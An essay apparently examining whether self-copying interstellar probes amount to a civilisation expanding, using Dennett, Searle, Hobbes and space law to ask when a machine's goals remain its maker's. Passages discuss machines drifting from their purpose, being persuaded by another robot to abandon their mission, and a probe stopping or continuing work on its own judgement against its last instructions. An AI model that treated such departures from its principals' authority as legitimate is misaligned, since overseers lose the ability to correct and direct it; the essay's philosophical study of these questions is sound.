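They concluded that any species intelligent enough to build such probes would see the danger and refuse. This assumes that a civilisation wouldn't regard whatever its probes became as itself. If descent from the first probe were enough, the senders should be delighted by a galaxy made entirely of probes, because their expansion would be as complete as possible. Part of the objection is that the probes would use the home planet as raw material too. But even a sender whose home was safe might be appalled to see the galaxy turned into machines that only copied themselves.

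A civilisation can have good reason not to launch probes even if they are very unlikely to change after launch. Suppose the chance of a runaway is one in a million. With the home planet and the whole galaxy at stake, a cautious civilisation might reasonably refuse, but if it launched anyway, its probes would almost certainly never run away. So Sagan and Newman could be right about what wise senders would do even if probes hardly ever become someone else. Their answer to Tipler also assumes that every sender is wise.

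In his 1986 letter, Tipler objected on moral grounds to Sagan's idea that an advanced civilisation would stop intelligent machines from spreading. He wrote that it is no more acceptable to restrict the reproduction of a person with metallic skin than that of a black-skinned person. If he is right, this counts against Benford's boundary, which would confine people who already exist, but not against refusing to build the machines, which would confine nobody. A sender who shared Tipler's morals would have more reason to hesitate before building them, knowing that it would have no right to restrain them once they existed.

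### Whether safe copying keeps the probes the same

Wiley gives the most detailed reply to Sagan and Newman. He complains that a single thirty-year-old argument had led later researchers to leave self-replicating probes out of their models, and he doesn't think it deserved so much influence.

Wiley repeats Tipler's point that engineers could make sure a faulty copy wouldn't work, and suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from the program that will almost always change if the program does. His evidence is ordinary computer memory, which leaks charge so quickly that the computer has to refresh every bit thousands of times a second, yet almost never leaves an error uncorrected. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) is a little more cautious, expecting protection similar to biology's and possibly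 better.

Wiley then uses the comparison with cancer to estimate the risk. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, while exploring the galaxy takes 100,000 times fewer copyings, about 100 billion, or roughly one for each star. If engineers did no better than evolution, he reasons, the chance of a cancerous probe appearing anywhere in the galaxy would be about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

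The comparison is useful, but it makes the probes look easier to control than they are. A body can find and kill many of its abnormal cells because they are all in one place, whereas a faulty probe may be light years from anything that could stop it. Wiley expects an advanced probe to recognise when one of its offspring is badly abnormal. This would help with bad copies, but not if the parent's own judgement had gone wrong.

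Ellery, in *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate*, describes a more mechanical safeguard. It counts the number of times a probe has been copied and degrades the probe's memory when the count reaches a limit, imitating the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide. He admits that preventing runaway copying requires several layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

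A counter of this kind is hard to set for galactic distances. Suppose each copy inherits its parent's count, as a cell does, and each trip covers ten light years, as Ellery assumes. A limit of 24 copyings would stop the probes 240 light years from home. A limit of 10,000 would let them cross the galaxy, but about a hundred doublings would be enough to consume it. To cross safely, the probes would also need a rule against copying where there are already enough of them, and that rule could fail too.

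Wiley's other reply is that the two sides imagine different kinds of machine. Sagan and Newman's camp, he says, imagines a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly adds self-replication to a probe like our own. Tipler's camp imagines a far more advanced civilisation that builds a brilliant probe for benevolent exploration. Wiley thinks the first picture reflects "biological bias", the belief that computers can't match the human mind. He proposes that if we can't imagine the cancer scenario happening to brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, we should dismiss it for probes as well.

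Wiley's test assumes that the explorers are wise, but part of the dispute is whether a probe's wisdom would survive thousands of copyings. The test also supports the view that the probes are separate agents. Wise humans exploring the galaxy probably wouldn't devour it, but after 100,000 years they would have plans of their own rather than follow their ancestors' orders. A probe with enough judgement to pass the test could presumably form its own plans too, even without copying errors. A read-only machine might be more obedient, but it would also be less able to notice that its instructions had stopped making sense.

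Wiley also answers an argument by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand that mutated probes would prey on the others and slow their spread, perhaps creating a food web of machines. (Kipping notes that Sagan and Newman had suggested some civilisations might build such predators on purpose.) Wiley replies that the predators have to catch the normal probes, which head outwards at top speed and stop only to copy themselves. The predators have to stop and copy themselves too, so their territory would spread as a smaller disc inside that of the normal probes, though he grants that the galaxy isn't infinite.

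This is a good answer to the claim that exploration would stall, but it protects only the frontier. Behind the frontier, predators could take over one system after another until the normal probes survived mainly as a thin ring at the outer edge. The galaxy would still fill with machines, all descended from the first probe. But most of them would survive by dismantling the machines the civilisation had meant to send, and it would be strange to say that the civilisation had expanded into the region they held.

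## The view that sending machines and expanding are different projects

Humans have landed machines on Venus, Mars and Saturn's moon Titan without colonising any of them. The lander that reached Titan in 2005 transmitted for little more than an hour and hasn't worked since. If we can send machines to places we have no plan to occupy, other civilisations could do the same around other stars. Such a probe is an emissary, a machine that acts on its sender's behalf in a place where the sender may have no other interest. Finding one wouldn't show that its sender was expanding, because a civilisation could have emissaries everywhere without ever leaving home.

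### Bracewell's messengers

The idea of an interstellar emissary is older than the idea of a self-copying probe. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell wrote *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) while Frank Drake was preparing to listen for alien radio signals. Bracewell doubted that anyone would be transmitting to us. He supposed that the nearest superior civilisation was at least 100 light years away, with about a thousand likely stars within that range. To reach us by radio, it would have to run a thousand powerful transmitters for many years, and for nearly all of the Earth's history nobody here could have heard the signals.

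Bracewell thought that such a civilisation might instead send a thousand "modest probes", one to each star. Each would orbit at a distance where planets have mild temperatures, draw its power from the star and listen for radio. If it detected a signal, it would send it back, and we would notice an echo delayed by seconds or minutes. If we then repeated the echo, the probe would register that we had noticed it, run some tests and begin its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation. Bracewell wanted it to carry a large store of information and a computer good enough to hold a conversation, because asking a question and getting an answer across 100 light years would take 200 years.

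Bracewell's probes take only a little sunlight from the systems they watch. He expected their senders' "exploration and other activity would be intense" in the planetary systems next to their own, with probes sent to the stars beyond. Anyone who found a probe here could reasonably infer that somebody had sent it, but would be wrong to conclude that the solar system was part of the sender's territory. Bracewell thought that contact would bring us into a chain of civilisations already talking to one another, which is more like joining a group than being annexed.

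Messengers also need a sender that lasts, whereas a settlement can carry on without its home planet. Bracewell calculated that civilisations would be about 100 light years apart if they survived for 5 million years on average, but 2,000 light years apart if they survived for only 500 years, which he thought was too short for any traffic between the stars. A messenger that arrives after its senders have died can still deliver their message, but it can't put us in contact with them.

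Bracewell later wrote about expansion too, in *Preemption of the Galaxy by the first advanced civilization* (1982). He argued from life's tendency to inhabit every suitable niche and from the spread of a single tool-using, travelling population to all the habitable territory on Earth. He suggested that humans might be the galaxy's first intelligent species and might go on to populate it. In the same argument, he treated probes, like radio, as a means of communication. He evidently saw no need to derive expansion from the sending of probes, or the reverse.

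Centauri Dreams notes that Bracewell's probes did not copy themselves. Tipler added copying because putting a messenger around every star would otherwise be expensive. Centauri Dreams quotes his point that self-copying probes would spread "with no further expense to the original species". Copying therefore entered the debate partly as a way to save money on messengers, and a sender could want it for that reason alone.

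### The empire-state and the city-state

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that advanced civilisations are likely to watch the galaxy without settling it. He contrasts two models, which he calls oversimplified. The "empire-state" spreads among the stars, uses the resources of a large volume of space and keeps adding to its population. The "city-state" stays compact and tries to make the best use of what it has, above all for computation. Growing beyond a certain size makes it less efficient, because signals take longer to cross it and are limited by noise and bandwidth.

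Ćirković thinks that the usual expectation that civilisations will build empires rests on biological motives. A species that fills every available niche improves its chances of survival and faces less competition. Animals put great effort into producing and protecting offspring because natural selection favoured those that did. The members of Dick's postbiological civilisation would have no genes to pass on. They could copy themselves whenever they liked, and it isn't clear what "parent" or "kin" would mean to them. Ćirković accuses many writers on the far future of inconsistency, because they explain human behaviour by evolution and expect our descendants to leave biology behind, but still to pursue evolutionary aims with better technology.

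He also argues against the other motives for expansion. Nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, should make resources go so much further that nobody needs an empire to get them. He doubts that religious fervour or a sense of moral superiority will matter much. He does not accept Tipler's view that the death of the home star must eventually force a civilisation out. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times as much. A civilisation able to tap that energy could stay long after its star had stopped shining. Finally, anyone who wants to reshape their surroundings could do so far more easily in a simulation.

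Ćirković expects a city-state to monitor the rest of the galaxy closely, using "big eyes", "big ears" and an array of miniature interstellar probes, much as the cities of ancient Greece kept agents and scouts outside their territories. The comparison supports the claim that scouting and settling are different well, since Athens could send a spy to Sparta without making Sparta part of Athens. It gives weaker support to the claim that cities that scout don't expand, because Corinth founded Syracuse and Athens acquired an empire.

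Ćirković allows that his city-state might also do more than watch, using nearby planetary systems by "bringing resources back home instead of truly colonizing them". He also predicts a "vicarious 'silicon colonization'" of valuable resources in space, in which machines would colonise on someone else's behalf, in place of any direct human presence. This is close to Tipler's picture of machines that make a star system's resources available to their makers, and it resembles the oil company with its unstaffed platform. If expansion means lasting use of other star systems, silicon colonisation is expansion, even if nobody ever lives there.

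Ćirković and Tipler disagree partly about words. Both allow that a civilisation's machines might work around other stars for its benefit, but Ćirković doesn't count this as true colonisation if the machines send the goods home. They also disagree about how far the machines would spread. A civilisation that mines the three nearest star systems has expanded, but its machines wouldn't reach our solar system.

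### Copying and staying

The literature does not consistently distinguish sending probes from colonising. Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, treat exploration by probe as separate from colonisation and able to spread faster. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) instead treats launching probes as part of colonisation. It estimates that humanity can reach between 1 billion and 10 billion galaxies, and would need to launch between 1 billion and 1 trillion probes to do so.

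Both usages can be right, because they suit different machines. To choose between them, it helps to ask whether the machine copies itself, and whether it stays and uses the system's resources. Bracewell's original messenger stays, but it uses so little that it belongs with machines that only visit. According to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info, he later decided that a messenger need only fly through a system, and would be smaller and much cheaper without the rockets needed to stop.

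| | Does not stay and use resources | Stays and uses resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not copy itself** | Bracewell's messenger, waiting in orbit or flying past: not expansion | A robot mine that ships metal home to Ćirković's city-state: expansion, though nobody settles |
| **Copies itself** | A scout that makes a copy or two, reports home and shuts down: not expansion, provided that it really stops | Tipler's machine, building habitats from local asteroids: expansion, provided that it acts for its sender |

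Self-copying does not change the verdict in either column of the table. A robot mine is an expansion even if it never copies itself, and a scout can copy itself across the whole galaxy and still give its sender only reports. But the self-copying scout is harder to classify than it appears in the table, because it has to use resources to copy itself.

### When watching becomes occupying

In Freitas's 1980 design, a package lands on a moon 100 kilometres across and grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. Even if the probe was sent only to explore, the factory has to process about 60 billion tonnes of rock to build one new probe, mostly because the probe needs molybdenum and the moon has very little of it. The diggers would leave a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius, covering about 4 per cent of the moon's surface.

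Freitas asked whether a probe that did this in an inhabited system would be appropriating it. He called the loss of material "de minimis", too small to matter. A single moon of that size could supply about 40,000 probes, and a typical giant planet has enough fuel for 10 trillion. Even so, he expected humans to try to destroy or disable a probe that started copying itself on one of Jupiter's moons without asking us. He was probably right, but our anger would be about trespass, and a probe can trespass and take material without occupying the system.

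How long a factory operates seems a better test of expansion than its tonnage, though it doesn't give a clear answer either. Freitas's factory would work for 1,000 years before launching its first probe, and we call Rome's hold on Britain an occupation even though it lasted less than 400 years. But suppose that each factory makes two probes and then shuts down for good. At six light years per hop, the working factories would form a band less than ten light years thick at the edge of the explored region, with only old pits behind them. The probes would have used every system they reached without keeping any, which looks more like messy exploration than expansion.

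If Freitas's probes made one copy at each of 100 billion stars, they would dig up only about as much rock as there is in the Earth. A sender that cared only about knowledge might well think a survey of the whole galaxy was worth that much material, especially if none of it came from home.

Such a sender would also have good reason to use self-copying machines. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* compares the two designs by cost and by how quickly they return information. Probes that visit one star each do better for surveys of up to about 1,000 stars, or 100 light years. For surveys of more than a million stars, reaching beyond 1,000 light years, self-copying probes do better than even non-copying probes that keep moving from star to star. If a self-copying probe costs 100 times as much to build as an ordinary one, it becomes the cheaper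 choice beyond about 100 stars. Curiosity alone could therefore lead a civilisation to start mining other systems, if it wanted to survey enough of them. The paper also suggests a compromise in which a probe copies itself only after flying past several stars, so that fewer systems would be mined.

The harder problem is that such a scout differs from an occupier only in when it stops growing. Freitas calculated that if the package on the moon grew for 1,000 years before building probes, instead of 500, the factory would reach 270 million tonnes and produce three probes every two years. After 1,500 years of growth, the factory could use up the moon in 33 years. An observer watching it dig could not tell during the first 500 years whether it was a scout or an occupier.

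The sender might also change its mind. Freitas (1983), in *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, suggested that a self-copying probe could build a radio beacon on arrival, or could terraform planets (make them habitable for its makers) "by remote command as a prelude to colonisation". *More Recent Developments*, a survey of later work on self-reproducing machines, quotes Tipler's similar remark that such a machine "can be instructed by radio to make the latest devices". Bracewell's messenger has no factory, so no order from home could turn it into a settler. A sender that launches self-copying scouts keeps the option of expanding later, at least near home, where its orders would arrive within a century or so, but it has not expanded unless it uses that option.

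### Reasons to expand that might remain

Even if Ćirković is right about biological motives, he has shown only that one set of reasons for expanding would disappear. Beings that evolution didn't shape needn't want large families, but they might want other things that lead them outwards.

In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, one of Ćirković's own examples, uploaded minds live in virtual cities and can send copies of themselves on long voyages using few resources. Ćirković points out that no biological imperative drives them, and adds that "the galaxy is simply large and they are expanding freely". This supports his claim that biology wouldn't explain their expansion, but they still expand. When a voyage takes almost no resources, a passing interest is enough for a civilisation to make one.

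Knowledge is another possible reason to expand. Ćirković suggests that the drive for knowledge in Dick's Intelligence Principle could replace biological drives. A society that lived by it would want computing power, which takes matter and energy. If it wanted a single mind that thought as fast as possible, it would do well to stay compact. But if it wanted as much total thinking as possible, a second city around another star would be as useful as the first, and the communication delay between them would hardly matter. Greater efficiency wouldn't necessarily reduce its demand for resources, just as Britain burned more coal as its steam engines improved.

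Safety is another possible motive for expanding. Freitas proposed that probes could preserve their senders' knowledge and culture for geological ages, and that a self-copying probe might rebuild the senders' species and civilisation after a disaster. A machine civilisation could value such a backup as much as a biological one would, since, according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals would tend to seek survival and resources. Ćirković's argument largely excludes this motive by definition, because the advanced civilisations he discusses are already immune to most threats to their existence. A civilisation without that immunity would still have a reason to spread out.

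Ćirković leaves more room for expansion in his later *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* (2016). He repeats that we shouldn't expect postbiological civilisations to have the "expansion drive" of biological ones. But he also writes that machines are much better than people at exploring and colonising space, and that natural selection might therefore give them a huge advantage in the galaxy. The two remarks are compatible if some machine civilisations expand for reasons of their own. Even if only a few did, they could end up holding most of the territory.

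In the same essay he rejects the "Hermit Hypothesis" that no civilisation ever expands beyond its home system or becomes detectable. It conflicts with non-exclusivity, David Brin's principle that behaviour will vary among civilisations unless something enforces uniformity. City-states aren't quite hermits, since they send out probes. But the 2008 paper's claim that galactic empires are very rare or non-existent has much the same problem, because a single exception might be enough to fill the galaxy.

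None of this refutes the claim that sending and expanding are different projects, which requires only that a civilisation can do one without the other. Ćirković's prediction that hardly anyone builds an empire needs more support. The 2008 paper mentions one possible mechanism, Parkinson's idea that efficient city-states could contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. But the city-states would need machines far from home that could stop an expanding rival, and would probably have to keep them there for as long as rivals might appear. Policing the galaxy in this way would go well beyond scouting, and neighbours might find it hard to tell the city-states from an empire.

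## When a machine's goals count as its maker's

Tipler thought that whatever the machines held would be available to their makers, while Jones and Smith thought that launching them would mean giving the galaxy away. They disagree partly about whose goals the machines would be pursuing. A probe that digs up a moon to build another probe has a goal at least in the sense that its behaviour is organised around an outcome. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a goal could belong to the machine itself or would always derive from its builder's goals. Most of their examples are simple machines, such as chess computers and vending machines, but one closely resembles a probe.

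### The robot and the sleeper

An encyclopedia entry is about whales only because people wrote it and use it to learn about whales. Philosophers call this "aboutness" intentionality, and beliefs and goals have it as well as intentions in the everyday sense. The entry's intentionality is derived, because it depends on the people who write and read it. A chess computer's goal of beating its opponent is derived for the same reason. Many philosophers hold that human thoughts instead have original intentionality, which means they are about things without getting their meaning from anyone else.

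Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attacked this contrast with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and something has to protect and power the capsule for more than 400 years. The sleeper's children will be dead long before then, and more distant descendants may not care. A fixed installation in a well-chosen spot might work, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. The sleeper therefore builds a giant robot and hibernates inside it.

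Since the sleeper can't give it orders, the robot has to find its own energy, notice danger and make new plans when circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it may have to compete with their robots for fuel and water, so it also needs to judge when an alliance would help. It will set itself secondary goals that it expects to help keep the sleeper alive, and some of these may take it far away on projects lasting a century, perhaps unwisely. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for another.

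The sleeper can't supervise the robot, just as a sender can't supervise a probe across the signal delay. But the sleeper has two advantages over the sender. If the robot abandons the capsule, the sleeper suffers, whereas a distant probe could drop its mission long before its sender noticed. The sleeper also expects to wake up and take charge again.

The philosophers Dennett was arguing against held that the robot would have only derived intentionality, however clever it was. Dennett replied that if being designed for someone else's benefit makes the robot's goals merely derived, then ours are too, because we are related to our genes roughly as the robot is related to its sleeper. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't see danger coming or work out what to do about it, but natural selection has produced bodies and brains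 that do this in ways that tend to preserve the genes. Dennett accepted that our intentionality is derived, and thought that it is real but comes from natural selection, which has no mind and represents nothing.

The parallel weakens the simplest argument that a probe's goals belong to its maker, which is that the maker put them there. A mother's love for her child is her own even though it evolved. But the parallel doesn't show that the probe's goals belong to the probe. Dennett himself pointed out that the robot was designed by a conscious engineer with foresight and we were not. He thought this made no difference to where meaning comes from, but it does seem to matter for ownership, because a sender has wishes that its probes can disappoint, whereas a person who decides against having children can't disappoint their genes, which have no wishes.

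### How a machine can depart from its purpose without breaking

Dennett wrote that preserving our genes is our original reason for existing, but that we can learn to ignore it, using the intelligence our genes gave us. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy is using the same ability to reflect and plan that helped his ancestors survive and have children, and nothing has gone wrong in his body or brain.

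The sleeper's robot could depart from its purpose in the same way. Its owner gave it the ability to weigh offers of alliance, and another robot made one that it found convincing. An engineer who took it apart might find every component working as designed. Ellery's and Wiley's safeguards against copying errors would not help with a probe that changed in this way.

A machine can also acquire a new purpose without changing at all. Dennett's example is the "two-bitser", a coin tester in an American drinks machine. If it accepts a worthless metal disc, it has made a mistake, but only because its designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. Suppose somebody ships the tester to Panama. American mints used the same stock for US quarters and for the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, and a vending machine can't tell the two apart. In Panama the tester's job is to accept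 quarter-balboas, so accepting an American quarter now counts as a mistake.

Dennett thought that the tester's first act in Panama would count as detecting a quarter-balboa if the local Pepsi franchise had chosen it for that job. If it had arrived by accident, its first act would mean nothing, although somebody could soon put it to use. Similarly, a civilisation that found another's probe and began relaying messages through it could give the probe a new function without opening it. So we can't always tell whose purposes a machine serves by examining it, even in perfect detail.

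Dennett also questioned how much authority a maker's intention has. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. He saw no deeper fact that would settle whether it is really a watch or a paperweight. He thought that what a thing does well is usually a more reliable guide to its purpose than the history of its design.

This may be good advice about functions, but we can't use it to judge whether a probe is carrying out its sender's wishes. If a survey probe turned out to be mediocre at surveying and excellent at mining, its sender would still have wanted a survey.

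### A reply on behalf of original intentionality

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett wrote that he was dumbfounded to see philosophers dismiss his argument as too radical, when the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But a philosopher can accept the biology and still reject the conclusion he drew from it. John Searle, one of the philosophers Dennett was arguing against, had already supplied most of what such a reply needs in their 1982 exchange in *The New York Review of Books*.

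Searle held that the workings of the brain cause mental states such as thirst, and that these states are real features of the brain. He compared them to the liquidity of water, which is a real feature of the water caused by the behaviour of its molecules. The comparison suggests an answer to the argument from genes. A chemist can make water by burning hydrogen, but the water's liquidity comes from its molecules, not from the chemist. Likewise, natural selection made our brains, but once a brain exists, its own workings may produce thoughts about whales. The encyclopedia can't do this, because the ink on its pages needs readers to connect it to whales.

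If this is right, intentionality can be "derived" in two senses, either because of its history or because it still depends on somebody else. Dennett's parallel shows that our intentionality is derived in the historical sense. Searle can accept this and still deny that our thoughts now depend on anyone else for their meaning.

Searle also argued that a machine could behave exactly as a person does without having any mental states. In his best-known argument, a man in a room follows rules for manipulating symbols and answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to make symbols mean anything to the system running it. But he allowed that anything with causal powers equivalent to a brain's could have a mind, whether or not it was alive. On his view, a probe could have goals of its own from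 the start if its artificial brain had those powers, but it could never have them just by running a program.

Dennett answered that these extra powers would be mysterious, because by Searle's own account they would make no difference to behaviour. The objection limits how much we can learn about probes from Searle's view, though it doesn't refute him. Suppose a probe that only ran a program stopped surveying planets and began to dismantle them. Searle would say that it had no goals of its own in the strict sense, but it would still have destroyed the planets and failed to do what its sender wanted.

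His view also makes it hard to say what happens when the senders die out. *Lippard on Original vs. Derived Intentionality* (2006), a blog post, describes a robot, built by humans, that forms internal representations of its surroundings. After all humans die out, the robot carries on, and an intelligent alien species finds it and works out what its representations correspond to. If the robot's states had meaning only because of humans, it isn't clear what gives them meaning now. The makers' past intentions might be enough, much as a Roman inscription still means what the mason meant by it, but then the probe's goals will count as the senders' for ever, whatever the probe does and whatever the senders come to want.

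Fred Dretske took a middle position. Dennett quotes him as saying that we could create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. Its states would at first mean only what its engineers had assigned to them, and it would have to learn from experience before they could have meanings of their own. This seems to fit probes well, because a read-only machine would remain a tool, while one that learned could gradually become an agent. Jerry Fodor objected that any line between learning and what follows it would be arbitrary, because nothing marks the point where learning ends.

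Self-copying creates a further difficulty for Dretske. A new probe might be built with its parent's memories. Since it didn't learn any of them itself, his rule seems to imply that its goals are not its own, even if its parent had acquired goals of its own. Each generation would have to learn for itself before its goals became its own. Dennett's reply to Dretske would avoid this odd result. He argued that if learning can give an individual's states their meaning, natural selection can do the same for states that a species inherits. A new probe could then inherit goals that are its own from the start.

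There is a similar dispute about action. *Machine Intentions* sets out the argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. Surprise is poor evidence of independence, since chess programs often surprise their programmers while still playing to win.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

A probe could have goals of its own and still work for its sender, as employees do. Computer ethicists have mostly asked whether a computer could become a moral agent in its own right. *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers, 2009) instead compares computers to people whose job is to act for somebody else, such as lawyers and stockbrokers. A lawyer has her own desires and opinions, but in court she pursues her client's interests, and her personal interest is in doing the job properly. Johnson and Powers call this surrogate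 agency.

Freitas's phrase "independent agent" is compatible with the view that a probe acts for its sender. A lawyer is independent in that she thinks for herself, which is partly why her client hired her. A probe that negotiated with strangers or chose where to go next could still be acting for its sender if it did so in the sender's interests and within the limits it was given.

Johnson and Powers also point out that a surrogate needs accurate information to act properly. Human agents are often responsible for keeping their own information up to date, but the adequacy of a computer agent's information depends on its program and on the person it serves. A distant probe can gather new information about the planets around it, but its information about its client's wishes is tens of thousands of years old. A client can sue a human agent who is careless or exceeds their authority, and Johnson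 and Powers suggest developing similar standards for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts them into operation. For a probe's sender, the time before launch may be the only opportunity. Powers later departed significantly from the joint work in a paper emphasising that some computers can learn abilities beyond those their original programs gave them.

Thomas Hobbes described the relationship between agent and client in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He called the person who acts the "actor" and the person who owns the act the "author". If an ambassador signs a treaty that the king gave him authority to sign, the treaty binds the king as firmly as if he had signed it himself. The king owns the act because he authorised the ambassador, even though he didn't choose each clause and may never have seen the final wording.

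Hobbes also limited this ownership, holding that the author is bound "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". An author who sets no limit owns everything the representative does, but if an actor falsely claims to have authority, the act is the actor's alone. A sender's ownership of what its probes do therefore depends heavily on how it words their instructions. If it told them to do whatever they judged best, it would own decisions it had never imagined, including terrible ones. But it could disown a probe that founded an empire if it had told its probes only to survey and report.

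But Hobbes was writing about acts that create obligations, and his actors are people who can knowingly keep to a commission or exceed it. If a probe is as simple as a clock, it can't be treated as the actor responsible when something goes wrong. The sender may not have wanted the result, but it can't claim that its representative exceeded its commission.

Under his rules, anyone who makes an agreement with an actor without knowing the actor's authority also does so at their own risk. A stranger who met a distant probe would have no practical way to check its authority. Modern commercial law often protects strangers better, since a firm that dismisses its agent may still have to honour the agent's deals with customers who haven't heard about the dismissal.

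### Responsibility without motives

Governments have already decided who is responsible for machines in space, and they did so without discussing the machines' goals. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor. Canada asked for compensation, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

The *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) sets the basic rules. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. Article VII makes a state liable for damage an object does to another treaty party if the state launched the object, paid or arranged for its launch, or provided the territory or facility. Article VIII says that the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction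 and control over it, and that being in space or on another world doesn't change who owns it.

These rules apply whether the object is obeying, malfunctioning or thinking for itself, so they would treat a survey satellite and Dennett's robot the same way. The treaty connects a machine to a state through its launch and registration, which are facts about its history. The sender can therefore remain responsible after the machine has stopped doing anything the sender wants, which is when people need such rules most.

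The rules fit self-copying probes less well. Article VIII covers objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", which might include a daughter probe built on a distant moon. But the article treats these as a kind of object launched into space, and the daughter probe is made of metal that was never launched. Article VII extends liability to an object's component parts, but a copy is not obviously a component of the original. The signal delay would also rule out the supervision and control that the treaty assumes. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so it would offer nothing to extraterrestrials whose moon a human probe had mined.

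Article II also bears on whether sending machines is expansion, because it forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. A state can own a factory on the Moon without owning the ground beneath it. Under similar rules, a sender that legally owned all its probes would still have no title to the places where they worked. But humans adopted this rule for themselves, and a sender could use up a moon without owning it.

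### Whose goals a civilisation has

Asking whether a probe shares its sender's goals assumes that the sender has goals. A person plainly does, but a civilisation may consist of billions of people who want different things. In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that some groups, such as companies and states, are agents over and above their members. For this, the members must be organised so that the group itself forms beliefs and goals and acts on them.

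The goals of such an agent are corporate attitudes, one of the three kinds of group attitude that List distinguishes in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. A corporate attitude belongs to the organised group and guides what it does, and it needn't match what the members think. An aggregate attitude only summarises the members' views, as an opinion poll does. A common attitude is one that every member holds, while knowing that the others hold it too.

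List illustrates the mismatch with majority voting, and it could easily arise in a decision to launch probes. Suppose a council of three will launch if and only if the probes are safe and the survey is worth its cost. One member believes both. Another thinks the probes are safe but the survey is a waste of money, and the third thinks the survey is worthwhile but the probes are dangerous. A majority accepts each point, but only one member accepts both and favours a launch. If the council votes on each point separately and acts on the results, it will launch. The survey is then the council's goal, although two of its three members opposed the launch.

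The probes would have a goal that most of the people who sent them never shared, but a group's goals need not be its members' goals. When soldiers carry out a government policy that most citizens oppose, we still call it the country's policy.

Many civilisations may not be group agents. Humanity has sent spacecraft out of the solar system, but it has no body that decides on its behalf, and the goals of those missions were NASA's. Hobbes thought that a multitude becomes one person when it has a single representative, but only with the consent of each member. It is hard to imagine billions of people all agreeing to a probe. If an agency or a sect launches probes, the probes' goals are at most those of the agency or the sect. Another group on the same planet might launch probes with different goals.

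The group that launched the probes may also disappear while its civilisation thrives. Pauer-Studer (2014) describes List and Pettit's account as functionalist, meaning that something is an agent because it has a method of turning its beliefs and motives into actions. If the agency that launched the probes closes and no other body takes over its decisions, nobody is left who could change the agency's mind about the survey. Its former employees might all regret the launch, but that would be an aggregate of their individual attitudes and not the agency's own regret.

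### Four tests and an abandoned survey

There are at least four tests of whether a probe's goal still counts as its sender's. A probe passes the first, origin, if its goal came from the sender. It passes the second, match of content, if it is trying to bring about what the sender wants. It passes the third, responsiveness, if it would change course on learning that the sender had changed its mind. It passes the fourth, endorsement, if the sender, knowing all the facts, would accept the probe's actions as its own.

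Suppose a civilisation sent out self-copying probes to survey the galaxy, and one of the probes' descendants is now mapping planets 50,000 light years from home. No copying error has altered its goal. Ten thousand years ago, the civilisation abandoned the survey and broadcast an order to stop. The order will not reach the probe for another 40,000 years, so the probe is still mapping.

The probe passes the test of origin, and nothing that happens at home can change that. Origin is enough for the kind of responsibility that the Outer Space Treaty assigns. If the probe wrecks an inhabited moon next year, the inhabitants can reasonably blame the civilisation that launched it, even though the survey is officially over. But we can learn very little from origin about the present relationship between probe and sender, since a probe that ignored an order to stop would also pass the test.

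Suppose a probe is still surveying after its senders have lost interest in surveys. Its goal matches what they wanted at launch but not what they want now. If some other civilisation had recently taken up surveying, the probe's goal might match that civilisation's present wishes much better. Nobody would conclude that the probe now belonged to that other civilisation, so a match can't be enough to make a goal the sender's.

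Whether the senders would endorse what the probe does depends on why they gave up. If listening for reports cost too much, they might be happy for the probe to continue, and even a little proud of it. If they came to think it wrong to mine other people's moons, they would disown what it was doing. Hobbes allowed for something like this later judgement when he wrote that people who have lost their reason can't be authors of what guardians do for them until they recover and judge it reasonable. If the senders are extinct, nobody can give or refuse an endorsement. We could ask what they would have said, but the answer might depend on whether we imagined them at launch or just before they died out.

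Responsiveness is harder to judge from outside. Two probes at that distance, one with a receiver and a rule to obey genuine orders from home and one with no receiver, would map the same planets in the same way for the next 40,000 years. Only the first would still be under its sender's authority, although no order could reach it yet. Responsiveness seems to matter more than any of the other tests for whether a probe still acts on its sender's behalf, because only a responsive probe's goals would change with its sender's.

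A clever probe might stop mapping without being ordered to. It could reason that after such a long time its senders had probably lost interest, much as a lawyer who can't reach her client may have to act on her best guess about what the client would want. It isn't obvious whether stopping would be more loyal than continuing. Stopping would disobey the only instructions the probe had, but it would match its senders' present wishes if the guess was right. If the guess was wrong, the probe would have abandoned a survey they were still waiting for.

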